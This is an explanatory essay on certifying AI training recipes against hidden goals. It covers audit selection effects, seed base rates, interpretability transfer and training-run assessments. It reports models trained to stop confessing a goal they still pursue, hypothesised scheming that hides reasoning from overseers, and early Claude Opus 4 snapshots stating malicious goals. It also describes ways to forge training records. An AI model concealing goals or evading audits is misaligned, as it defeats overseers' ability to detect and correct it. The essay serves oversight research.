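Suppose half of a recipe's seeds produce a yellow-seeker, and the developer releases the first model that passes the 80 per cent audit. Each run is independent, so the released model is a random draw from the models that pass. It has a 17 per cent chance of being a yellow-seeker, the same as if the first model trained had passed. The developer needs fewer than two runs on average, and the risk falls from 50 per cent to 17 per cent.

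The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer who tries one training idea after another, discarding each AI that fails a misalignment test. In its example, 10 per cent of ideas produce an aligned AI, 90 per cent of aligned AIs pass the test, and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail it. The first AI to pass therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, compared with 10 per cent without the test.

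The argument requires the draws to be independent. One reader of the post objected that ideas for alignment may well succeed or fail together, and the same could be true of seeds. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that every seed gives a yellow-seeker and that none does. The chance that a single model is a yellow-seeker is still 50 per cent, falling to 17 per cent if it passes the audit. But if the developer trains up to ten models and announces only that one of them passed, the auditor should barely lower the estimate, from 50 per cent to 47. Even if all ten were yellow-seekers, there would be an 89 per cent chance that the audit missed at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

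If the developer disclosed that four models had failed before the fifth passed, the auditor could be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the recipe always gives yellow-seekers and that the audit had wrongly passed the fifth. A developer who keeps a passing seed should report every seed that failed, because the failures are evidence about the base rate, which takes many runs to estimate.

Training with independent seeds doesn't remove the audit's blind spots either. If the channel explanation of the maze results is right, an auditor who tests only with red lines would pass an agent that relies on the red channel, even though that agent would go to the gem if the line were green. If the developer runs the same test on every new seed and discards the failures, a higher share of the remaining agents will rely on red than the recipe produces. Adding a test with green lines would help, but repeating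 the same audit on the chosen agent would not.

Releasing the model with the best audit score is riskier than releasing the first one that passes. Suppose 2 per cent of a recipe's models have an unwanted goal and hide it so well that they get a perfect score, which clean models hardly ever do. A developer who trains one model and releases it if it passes has about a 2 per cent chance of releasing a model with the hidden goal. For a developer who trains a hundred and releases the one with the best score, the chance is about 87 per cent, because at least one of the hundred is that likely to have the hidden goal. A developer choosing by score would also have picked Bakman and colleagues' deliberately fragile Mistral over the ordinary version, because it looked safer before its update.

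### Changing the recipe until the audit passes

Instead of trying another seed, the developer may change the recipe. Unlike a new seed, a new recipe can lower the base rate of unintended goals. Placing the coin at random positions in a few training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, and a later audit that appeared to show such an agent pursuing the coin would have been correct.

A change can also lower the audit's sensitivity. The most direct way is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the audit. The forum post assumes that a misaligned model which fails needs only a small change in its weights to pass. If so, training will probably make that small change and leave the misalignment in place. The chance that the AI is aligned would then stay at 10 per cent even after a pass. The post describes this as a judgement about how training behaves that cannot be proved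 from the setup.

The replication of Anthropic's auditing game shows that training can stop a model from confessing a goal it still pursues. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted the model to hide its goal, so they collected conversations in which it confessed and trained it not to. Afterwards it almost never confessed under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the secret, but it exploited the reward models' mistakes as much as before.

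Most developers do something in between. They audit a model, look at what went wrong, adjust the recipe and audit the next model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that this searches more effectively than drawing ideas at random, and that it can fit the recipe to the test. It also notes that machine-learning researchers routinely use held-back data to choose between models, which usually distorts the results much less than training on those data. But that experience comes from ordinary performance measures, and the distortion could be worse with a model that hides a goal.

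A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the sharp division between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already overlap with many measures of alignment, so the developer has to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and this choice determines how well anyone can measure alignment afterwards.

If an audit finds that an agent follows colour, the developer can address the cause by adding lines of every colour to the training data. Adding the audit's own mazes with the right answers may teach the agent only those mazes. After either change, the sensitivity measured on the old recipe no longer clearly applies, and an auditor would want at least one test that the developer did not use in making the changes.

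### Do interpretability tools work on a retrained copy?

Auditing each model would take much less work if an auditor could build one good tool and use it on every model trained with the same recipe. Whether this works depends mostly on whether the models share a pretraining run.

Tools built for a model often still work after it is fine-tuned. In the replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder built for the original Llama. One of its features became active when the fine-tuned model exploited the reward models' mistakes. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers were unsure whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

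Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that an autoencoder built for a base model described its fine-tuned versions as well as it described the base. But when they mapped which features tend to be active together, two fine-tuned versions that differed only in the seed were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base. An auditor who compares one fine-tuned model with its base could easily mistake a peculiarity of that run for an effect of the recipe.

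An auditing tool built for one model can work less well on versions of that model that have been trained further. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. They used versions built for four models and applied each to 20 lightly fine-tuned descendants that each concealed a secret word. On three of the four models, the tool worked about as well on the descendants as on the original. On the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it did worse on the descendants, especially on prompts that touched on the secret, which are the ones an auditor would care about. The tool was unusable on a version of another model that had been trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code.

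A retrained copy is a harder case. Different weights can compute the same function, so two pretraining runs may represent the same concept in different places. A probe assigns a weight to each place, so a probe made for one run can't be expected to work on another.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, most of them with 50 seeds. They compared attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point, across copies of the same design trained from different seeds. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of the other copies for the head that behaved most like it. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads without a close match tended to matter more to the model's performance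 in later layers than in earlier ones. If an auditor finds that a middle-layer head drives some behaviour in one copy, another copy may have no such head.

The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more similar across copies, which suggests that copies hold similar information even when they compute it differently. But Bali and colleagues compared the streams using a measure that ignores rotations, so a probe built for one stream can fail on another even when the two score as nearly identical.

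Translating between models can fix some of this. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned map to transfer probes from a small language model to a larger one. The probes worked reasonably well on most subjects, but were poor at telling programming languages or human languages apart until they were retrained on the larger model. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated directions for steering a model towards a concept, and the directions kept much of their effect.

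Those experiments involved concepts that every language model learns. But if a goal depends on the seed, the next copy may not have it, or may have another unwanted goal in its place. A translated detector could show that the old goal is absent and miss the new one.

Rebuilding the tools for each copy adds more randomness, because autoencoders also depend on their own seed. Two autoencoders trained on the same model often share fewer than half of their features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. A hidden goal that seldom affects behaviour would probably correspond to a rare feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In an artificial test with known features, separate autoencoders recovered the same general region of a model's activity even when their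 individual features did not match. Still, an auditor who finds no suspicious feature with one autoencoder would do well to train another.

None of these studies tested whether a detector for a hidden goal, built on a model from one pretraining run, works on a model from another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most developers release only one version of each model, so outsiders have few retrained copies to study. The *PolyPythias* models are an exception, and their internal representations are largely stable across seeds. Researchers could plant the same goal in several of them, build a detector on one and see how often it works on the rest.

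## What would it take to certify a training recipe?

A passed audit gives more assurance when the recipe's base rate is low, and a developer who could show that it is very low might not need to audit every model. The direct way to estimate the base rate is to run the recipe many times with different seeds and audit each result. Cheaper methods each rely on an assumption that nobody has shown to hold for learned goals.

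### Counting clean runs

Suppose that a share p of a recipe's seeds produce the unwanted goal. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One clean run gives a bound of 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Ten clean runs lower the bound to 26 per cent, and 25 clean runs lower it to 11 per cent. For larger numbers of runs, n, the bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out a 1-in-500 outcome takes about 1,500 clean runs.

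The bound is a limit, not a best guess. After ten clean runs, someone who initially treated every base rate as equally likely would estimate a 1 in 12 chance that the next run has the goal. But that estimate depends on the starting assumption, and a sceptical regulator could reasonably start from a different one.

These figures assume a perfect audit. If the audit detects only a share s of the models that have the goal, a run that passes may still have it, and the bound becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

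| Runs that all pass | Perfect audit | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% | no limit |
| 25 | 11% | 14% | 23% | 56% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.40% | 1.0% |

More runs can make up for an audit that often misses a certain kind of goal. But if the audit never detects that kind of goal, s is zero for it, and no number of runs gives any bound.

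False alarms are another problem. An audit with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 75 of 1,500 models from a flawless recipe. The developer would have to investigate each one, because simply discarding them would weaken the certificate.

A single bad run also leaves the base rate very uncertain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one competent agent with an unusual preference among 512, which is compatible with a base rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

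### What the runs cost

For small agents, 1,500 runs are feasible. Each run of the simplified maze recipe takes 40 minutes of processor time, so 1,500 would take about 1,000 hours.

Language models take far more computation to train. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the starting weights. Each run used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 processor-hours. Twenty-five such runs would occupy those 256 processors for two months, and 1,500 for about ten years. Frontier models need more than a thousand times as much computation per run.

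Madaan and colleagues used ten runs to measure how much benchmark scores vary between seeds. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the final models averaged 70.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. A few runs can therefore be enough to estimate an average very precisely. But even if all ten models had passed a perfect audit for a particular goal, up to 26 per cent of the recipe's models could still have that goal, at 95 per cent confidence.

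Running all 13 benchmarks on one model took about 28 processor-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train it. A goal audit involves much more work than a set of benchmarks, but for a frontier model it would probably still cost far less than another pretraining run.

A developer can save money by certifying a narrower recipe that covers only post-training from a particular pretrained checkpoint. McCoy and colleagues could fine-tune BERT a hundred times because they never repeated its pretraining. This certificate would help a company that often repeats its post-training. It would not cover a new pretraining run, and testing a thousand post-training seeds would not show how often pretraining goes wrong.

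### Extrapolating from small models

A developer could instead run the recipe hundreds of times at a small scale and extrapolate. Research on capabilities gives some reason to think this could work. Zhao and colleagues looked at many seeds for each model size and found that apparently sudden jumps in ability with size came from a gradual change in the share of seeds that succeeded. If the share of seeds with an unwanted goal also changed gradually, a developer could measure it at several sizes and use the trend to estimate it at full size.

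The main objection is that a small model may lack the goal only because it lacks an ability the goal requires, such as planning several steps ahead. If none of a thousand small models has the goal, the developer has no trend to extrapolate, and the goal could start to appear at a size the developer has not tested. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* traces some sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns particular patterns of attention between words. If small models seldom learn those patterns, testing them would give little warning of a goal that depends on the patterns.

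Ordinary training metrics would not reveal the problem either. Zhao and colleagues measured training loss across 80 seeds and found that its distribution had one smooth peak, even though performance on some tasks split into separate clusters.

Small runs are probably most useful for finding problems. If one seed in fifty produces a yellow-seeker at small scale, the developer learns that the recipe allows yellow-seekers and can change it before paying for a large run.

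### Do all runs end in the same place?

If every seed led to the same goal, one correct audit would be enough to certify the recipe. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, sets out the conditions for this. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, of which the seed is only one.

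Hubinger and Hebbar suggest that path dependence could be high because a feature learned early removes the pressure to learn an alternative. In the maze, a network that already finds every line through the red channel makes few errors, so training puts little pressure on it to develop a detector that uses the green channel. Path dependence could instead be low because a better solution appears late in training and replaces whatever came before. Hubinger and Hebbar say they are mostly agnostic about which is typical.

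Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far language models from different seeds agree. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and they compared two models' probabilities, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

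KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum covers every possible next token x. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities become more different.

For the first 16 training steps, the models all gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they agreed by default. Up to about step 256, they became more similar as they learned how common each token is, which every run learns in the same way. Then they began to use context, and until about step 2,000 they grew apart, even though they were all getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

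This is partly good news for certification, because the larger models converged faster. But although the models ended up close together on common words, they disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the beginning. Models may also disagree in this way about an unwanted goal that appears only in unusual situations. The study also measured predictions in ordinary text rather than goals, and its largest model was small by current standards.

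To show by sampling that at least 499 runs in 500 share a goal, a developer would need about as many runs as before. Even that evidence may not be enough, because agreement between seeds doesn't imply that the recipe is robust to changes. Nearly every seed might lead to one goal, while a small edit to the first hundred steps led to another. Hubinger and Hebbar list agreement between seeds and robustness to changes as separate questions.

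### Predicting the goal from its simplicity

A developer who knew which goals training favours could predict the result without running anything. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, conjectures that training tends to find the simplest goal that earns the reward. It argues that a goal that takes fewer of the network's parameters to specify leaves more parameters free to vary, so it fills a larger region of the space of possible weights. In three dimensions, for example, fixing one coordinate leaves a plane and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to run into the plane.

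The conjecture fits the coin game, where "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "get the coin and go to the end". But the simpler goal there is the unwanted one, so knowing that training tends towards simple solutions would not have made the recipe safe. The conjecture also doesn't predict what happens when two solutions are equally simple. Finding a yellow line through the red channel is presumably no simpler than through the green one, which may be why the maze agents split.

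One reader of the essay suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. The essay reports no test of its conjecture but proposes training a few hundred networks to study how their solutions are distributed. The developer would then be sampling trained networks again, although a rule confirmed on small networks might make many large training runs unnecessary.

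Hubinger has studied such arguments at length for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. In the Inside View interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he called the evidence from inductive biases "very weak".

### Writing down why the recipe should work

Hubinger has also proposed that developers explain, before they train a model, what they expect to get and why. In this explanation, which he calls a training story, developers describe how the desired model would work internally and argue that any model working that way would be safe. They also argue that the recipe will produce such a model rather than another that would fit the training data equally well.

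In a training story for the maze agent, the developers might say that they want a network that recognises lines by their shape and plans a route to them. Such an agent would be safe because it would ignore other yellow objects. The reward rules out agents that cannot find yellow lines, but the developers must also explain why training would favour a shape detector over a colour detector, and they cannot. Writing the story would have shown them, before they trained any agents, that the recipe was inadequate.

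The method is therefore good at exposing gaps, and it produces claims that later evidence can refute. Hubinger's example was an image classifier that would recognise cats by the same visual cues people use, but researchers have since found that such networks often rely on different cues.

Writing a training story that justifies confidence is much harder. The argument must hold for every model that fits the description, and the claim that training will favour the right model usually rests on the weak evidence about inductive biases. A story also gives no base rate, so it might persuade a reader that the intended goal is likely, but not that the chance of another goal is below one in 500. Hubinger's preferred remedy is to inspect the model's internals during training, but that would provide evidence about one run at a time.

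### Making the unwanted goal fail in training

The most practical route is to change the data so that an agent with the unwanted goal earns less reward. Varied levels already do this to some extent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, one way of choosing levels excludes the unwanted goal altogether.

Their proof uses regret, which is the reward an agent misses on a level. If V*(ℓ) is the best reward that any agent could get on level ℓ, and V(π, ℓ) is what agent π gets there, then

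regret(π, ℓ) = V*(ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent can ignore the true goal on rare levels and lose little reward. Minimax training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level, as if an opponent always picked the level where the agent does worst. If the agent heads for the yellow object whatever its shape, the opponent keeps choosing mazes where that object is not the line.

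An ideal agent that sees the whole level would have zero regret on every level. An agent within δ of that ideal therefore has regret of at most δ on every level, and so on any mixture of levels it later meets. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.01, an agent does not qualify if it walks past the line in even one possible maze and so earns nothing there.

The result holds for every agent that meets the training objective, whatever its seed, so it is a claim about what goals the recipe produces, in the behavioural sense of "goals". Its conditions are demanding: the developer must be able to generate the levels that separate the goals, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If the maze generator cannot produce gems, the theorem does not cover what the agent will do when it sees one.

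Training must also reach the objective, and sometimes it doesn't. To find the agent's worst level, the algorithm needs the best possible reward on each one. When nobody can calculate this exactly, the algorithm estimates it, for example from the highest reward the agent has received on that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this estimate in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that separated the goals had few chests, so the agent rarely did well on them by chance, and the algorithm underestimated how much better it could have done. The method that could edit levels did worse in this game than ordinary training on random levels.

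To rely on the theorem, a developer would have to audit each finished agent and confirm that it has low regret on every possible level, which would be very demanding.

### A guarantee that belongs to a procedure

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, control theory lets engineers guarantee that complex aircraft systems have an extremely low chance of failure, while modern machine learning offers no similar safety guarantee. Differential privacy is a different kind of guarantee that machine learning does offer, and it is proven for the training procedure itself, without sampling models.

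The idea is that one person's data should hardly affect the result. Let A be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, and smaller is better.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher asks people whether they have ever evaded tax, and tells each of them to answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and to give the opposite answer with probability 1/4. An evader is then three times as likely to say yes as a non-evader, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can prove this from the instructions before anybody answers. A thousand answers would not strengthen the proof, and no single answer could confirm or refute it.

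Private training of a neural network works in a similar way. At each step, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights, then adds enough random noise to mask a change of that size. A standard calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, usually with a tiny allowance for exceptions. The proof holds for any network and any data because it relies only on the limit and the noise. Further training on other people's data can undo a model's refusals, but it cannot weaken the privacy protection for the original data.

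Even this guarantee covers a model only if the code follows the written procedure. If a programmer forgets to add the noise, the proof doesn't apply to the resulting model.

### Why learned goals have no such proof

Differential privacy already limits how much one training record can change the base rate of an unwanted goal. This follows from applying the inequality to S, the set of all weights that give a model that goal. With ε = 1, adding a record could raise a base rate of 1 per cent to at most 2.7 per cent. That would give some protection against a saboteur who slipped in one document, but each further record multiplies the limit by about 2.7, and with five records it exceeds 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. The main limitation is that the inequality bounds only the ratio between two base rates, so both could be high.

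To prove that a base rate is low, a developer would need to define S precisely. For a goal, that means specifying which weights count as having it, based on what the model would do in situations nobody has listed. A privacy guarantee doesn't need such a definition, because its inequality holds for every set of results, including ones nobody has thought of.

The proof would also have to show why training produces one goal rather than another that earns the same reward. The data and the reward fit both goals equally well, so the proof would need facts about how this network and learning algorithm favour some solutions over others. No general theory provides those facts for large networks. Bengio and colleagues' proof for an honest predictor avoids this problem by assuming how training moves through the possible predictors.

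A privacy proof doesn't have to show which goal a model learns, because it relies on noise that makes training less sensitive to its data. A developer who wants the model to learn a particular goal needs training to respond strongly to the right features of the data, and noise doesn't help with that.

### How many runs do alignment studies use?

Without a proof, claims that a training method makes models safer depend on experiments, many of which use very few runs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used one run per condition. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The study followed up *Alignment Pretraining*, which had found that text about well-behaved AI made models better aligned.

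OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, another on the same number in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. It then gave all three the same reasoning training, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat, the two midtrained models had similar scores on most tests, and neither scored below the model that had skipped midtraining. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents.

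OpenAI had no good explanation for such reversals, but suggested that reading about misbehaviour might help a model learn good behaviour later. The reversals could also come from chance differences between runs, and one run per condition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A significance test based on a benchmark's questions doesn't settle this, because it measures uncertainty about these three models, not about retrained copies.

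The study shows that, in one set of runs from one pretrained model, this amount of midtraining had no large and consistent effect on realistic tests. That is useful evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, or a larger one in some other share of runs. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and limits its conclusion to this model.

Three training runs can be enough to show that a recipe's measured effect varies with the seed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested whether training a model to answer in a certain style also made it give more stereotyped answers. The increase was 1.24 percentage points with one seed, 0.57 with another and 0.66 with the third. The gap between the highest and lowest was larger than the smallest effect, and only the largest effect was clearly different from zero. The paper therefore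 reports a range instead of using a single run's value as the effect.

The seed can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. With one seed, the model trained on insecure code scored 0.33 points lower on alignment than the model trained on secure code. With the other, it scored 0.37 points higher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038) in the opposite direction from emergent misalignment.

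Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies reasoning in Greek rather than alignment, estimated that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison needs about 16σ²/d² runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. Chang and colleagues found that one model's jailbreak rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, so detecting a 3-point difference between two such recipes would take about 21 runs of each.

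Averages can also hide the differences between runs that matter most for safety. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated each experiment three times and reported the mean. Its main pattern held across four models and three tasks, so a chance result is unlikely. But a developer who plans to train and release one model also needs to know how much the runs differed, so such studies would be more useful if they published the result of every run.

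A large effect that appears in every run is good evidence that a method usually works, but much weaker evidence that it never fails. If a study trained three models with a new method and a perfect audit found the unwanted goal in none of them, up to 63 per cent of the models the method produces could still have that goal, at 95 per cent confidence.

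## Can inspecting the training run supply what is missing?

A developer who can't afford many runs, and whose audit may miss a hidden goal, can also look for evidence in the run that produced the model. Its records include checkpoints, the training data in order, the model's attempts at each task with the rewards they earned, and the changes the developer made along the way. These could show a goal forming, or a reward that encouraged it, when neither would be obvious from the recipe or the final weights.

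### Why a goal might be easier to see midway

In a 2026 essay, Apollo Research, which tested the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, proposes that outside experts examine the post-training of frontier models as well as the finished models. Apollo calls this a training-run assessment. The main target is scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend and hides this from them.

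Apollo argues that a finished model can scheme undetected only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave without being caught, and its reasoning is too obscure for auditors to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions.

According to the essay, scheming would most likely arise during reinforcement learning on long tasks. If a model has picked up an unwanted goal, pursuing it openly would lower its reward on some tasks. If the model plays along on those tasks instead, it earns more reward, and training reinforces the pretence. Playing along is difficult at first, so the model probably spells out some of its reasoning in its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer. An evaluator who reads that working could catch the pretence.

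The evidence would fade later in training. Each time training penalises open misbehaviour, the model learns more about what its overseers notice and becomes more cautious. Length penalties encourage it to stop writing out reasoning that has become routine. Training it to adopt a harmless style can also give its chain of thought that style, and a developer who finds alarming reasoning may train the model on better-looking examples.

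The evidence for this account is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported models that reason during training about how their work will be graded, and do so more as training continues, so some reasoning of this kind is readable. In one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo suggests that GPT-5.6 recognised tests too easily to need to say so, but recognising fewer tests could produce the same result.

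The author puts the chance at somewhat over 50 per cent that scheming would be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. The argument doesn't cover a goal that forms in pretraining. The author considers that unlikely, and would not expect anyone to detect such a goal during training without much better interpretability.

The Claude Opus 4 snapshots show why an auditor might want the training history. Some early snapshots stated malicious goals, and later training may have removed the goals or only the tendency to state them. An auditor who saw only the final model would not know to check which had happened. Inspecting the history would help less with the maze agents, because they have no chain of thought and do not conceal their goals.

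### What outsiders would examine

Checkpoint tests require the least access. The evaluator tests models saved during the run for signs such as seeking power or behaving well only to earn reward, and doesn't see the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the answers, or let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly, which allows follow-up questions. Either way, the evaluator needs the raw chains of thought. Competitors could use these in bulk to train a rival model, so Apollo suggests keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data leaves them.

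In a data inspection, the evaluator studies the example conversations, the reinforcement-learning tasks and their rewards, and the model's recorded attempts. Checkpoint tests can reveal misbehavior, but only these records can show whether training rewarded it. They may also show whether the cause was one faulty dataset, which the developer can remove, or a weak incentive spread over hundreds of tasks, which is harder to fix.

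These records are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also have an AI grader score the data according to the evaluator's instructions and share only the scores. However, the evaluator would probably need some raw data to improve those instructions.

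In a process review, the evaluator reads a log of the developer's decisions, including what prompted the developer to return to an earlier checkpoint, add data or repair a reward. Apollo expects developers to share such a log more readily than training data because they can remove sensitive details from it.

The log matters because repeated fixes are a form of optimization. A developer who sees alarming reasoning, adds training data and looks again is selecting for a model whose reasoning does not look alarming. Each fix may be sensible, but suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of removing a problem and a 10 per cent chance of only hiding the signs. After fixes for ten separate problems, the chance that at least one remains hidden is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The log would record how often the developer intervened, although, as Apollo acknowledges, nobody yet knows how much intervention is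 too much.

### Objections to assessing the run

The most practical objection to inspecting the training run is confidentiality. Limits on outgoing data can protect a large dataset, but not a one-sentence technique that an evaluator will remember after reading it. For such secrets, Apollo relies instead on non-disclosure agreements. Delay is less of a problem, since evaluators can work while training continues.

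Nobody has validated a method either. Researchers have not yet seen a model become a schemer in ordinary training, so they can't check whether an assessment would catch one. They could test assessments on runs in which someone planted a goal, but, as with audits of finished models, the results might not apply to goals that arise by accident. Outsiders also need access to develop methods, and developers have little reason to grant it before the methods exist. Apollo hopes to solve this problem with small pilot studies. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in developers adopting them.

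Some people at AI companies doubt that failures need such elaborate analysis. From talking to them, the essay's author has the impression that they think nearly every failure seen so far comes from something identifiable in the data, such as bad examples or a broken reward model. If they are right, ordinary debugging may be enough. Their experience is some evidence for this view, but it only covers failures that somebody noticed. The author also worries that teams under pressure have an incentive to settle on a simple explanation.

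Inspecting the training data is most useful when someone has planted a goal on purpose. For example, a model might serve a secret sponsor only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An auditor of the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but an inspector could find it in the training data. The data contains no comparable evidence of goals that arise from underspecification.

An assessment also covers only one run. If an inspector finds a reward that favours deception, the next run will have the same reward, because the reward is part of the recipe. But a clean result doesn't carry over to the next run, because a new seed may produce a different goal.

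### Does the record belong to the model?

An inspection is worthless if the developer hands over clean records from one run and releases a model from another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call a protocol for ruling this out a Proof-of-Training-Data (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023).

In their version, the developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the run containing the data, code, settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a few segments between checkpoints and applies a less demanding test to every segment.

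The cheaper test relies on short-lived memorisation. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss means prediction error. If the developer really trained on d between checkpoints 7 and 8, M should jump at checkpoint 8. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the text, there should be no jump.

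On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, testing 1 per cent of the training text was enough to expose invented checkpoints and skipped data. The checks took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. Secretly added data are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. It can detect a large addition, which moves the weights unusually far between two checkpoints, but it can miss a small one, including the few documents that might plant a backdoor.

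### Committing to a seed in advance

A dishonest developer might also forge a transcript by working backwards from the finished model. With a free choice of starting weights, the developer could pick some that are already close to the final ones, so that a short and innocent run ends in the right place. With a free choice of data order, the developer could arrange the examples so that they push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent both by calculating the seed from the data:

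s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody can predict without calculating it. The symbol ∘ joins the fingerprints end to end, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the developer chooses. A public procedure then turns s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one letter of one example gives a completely different s, so a developer can't pick convenient starting weights and then find data that lead to them.

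The developer can still try any of about four billion values of r. Choi and colleagues allow this so that developers can experiment with several seeds. But a developer could then train ten models and submit the transcript of whichever one passed its audit. An auditor could prevent this by supplying r after the developer had committed to the data. Even then, the developer could change a comma in the data and ask for a new r, so the auditor would have to count the requests and ask what became of the other runs.

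The scheme requires the training data to exist before training starts, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data. This is a serious gap, because Apollo thinks scheming is most likely to arise during reinforcement learning.

### Why an exact replay fails

Repeating a segment of training rarely reproduces the result exactly, which limits its use as a check. Even models that Chang and colleagues retrained with the same seed were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel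 units, and different types of processor split them differently.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia processor with the same seed and software. Repeated runs on one type produced identical models, but the model differed between types, with accuracies from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent. A verifier who compares weights from different processors must therefore tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit.

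Their solution is to calculate each intermediate result with extra digits and then round it. Rounding removes most of the differences, except when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If one processor gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies the choice. This produced identical models on all three types of processor, both for the image classifier and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step.

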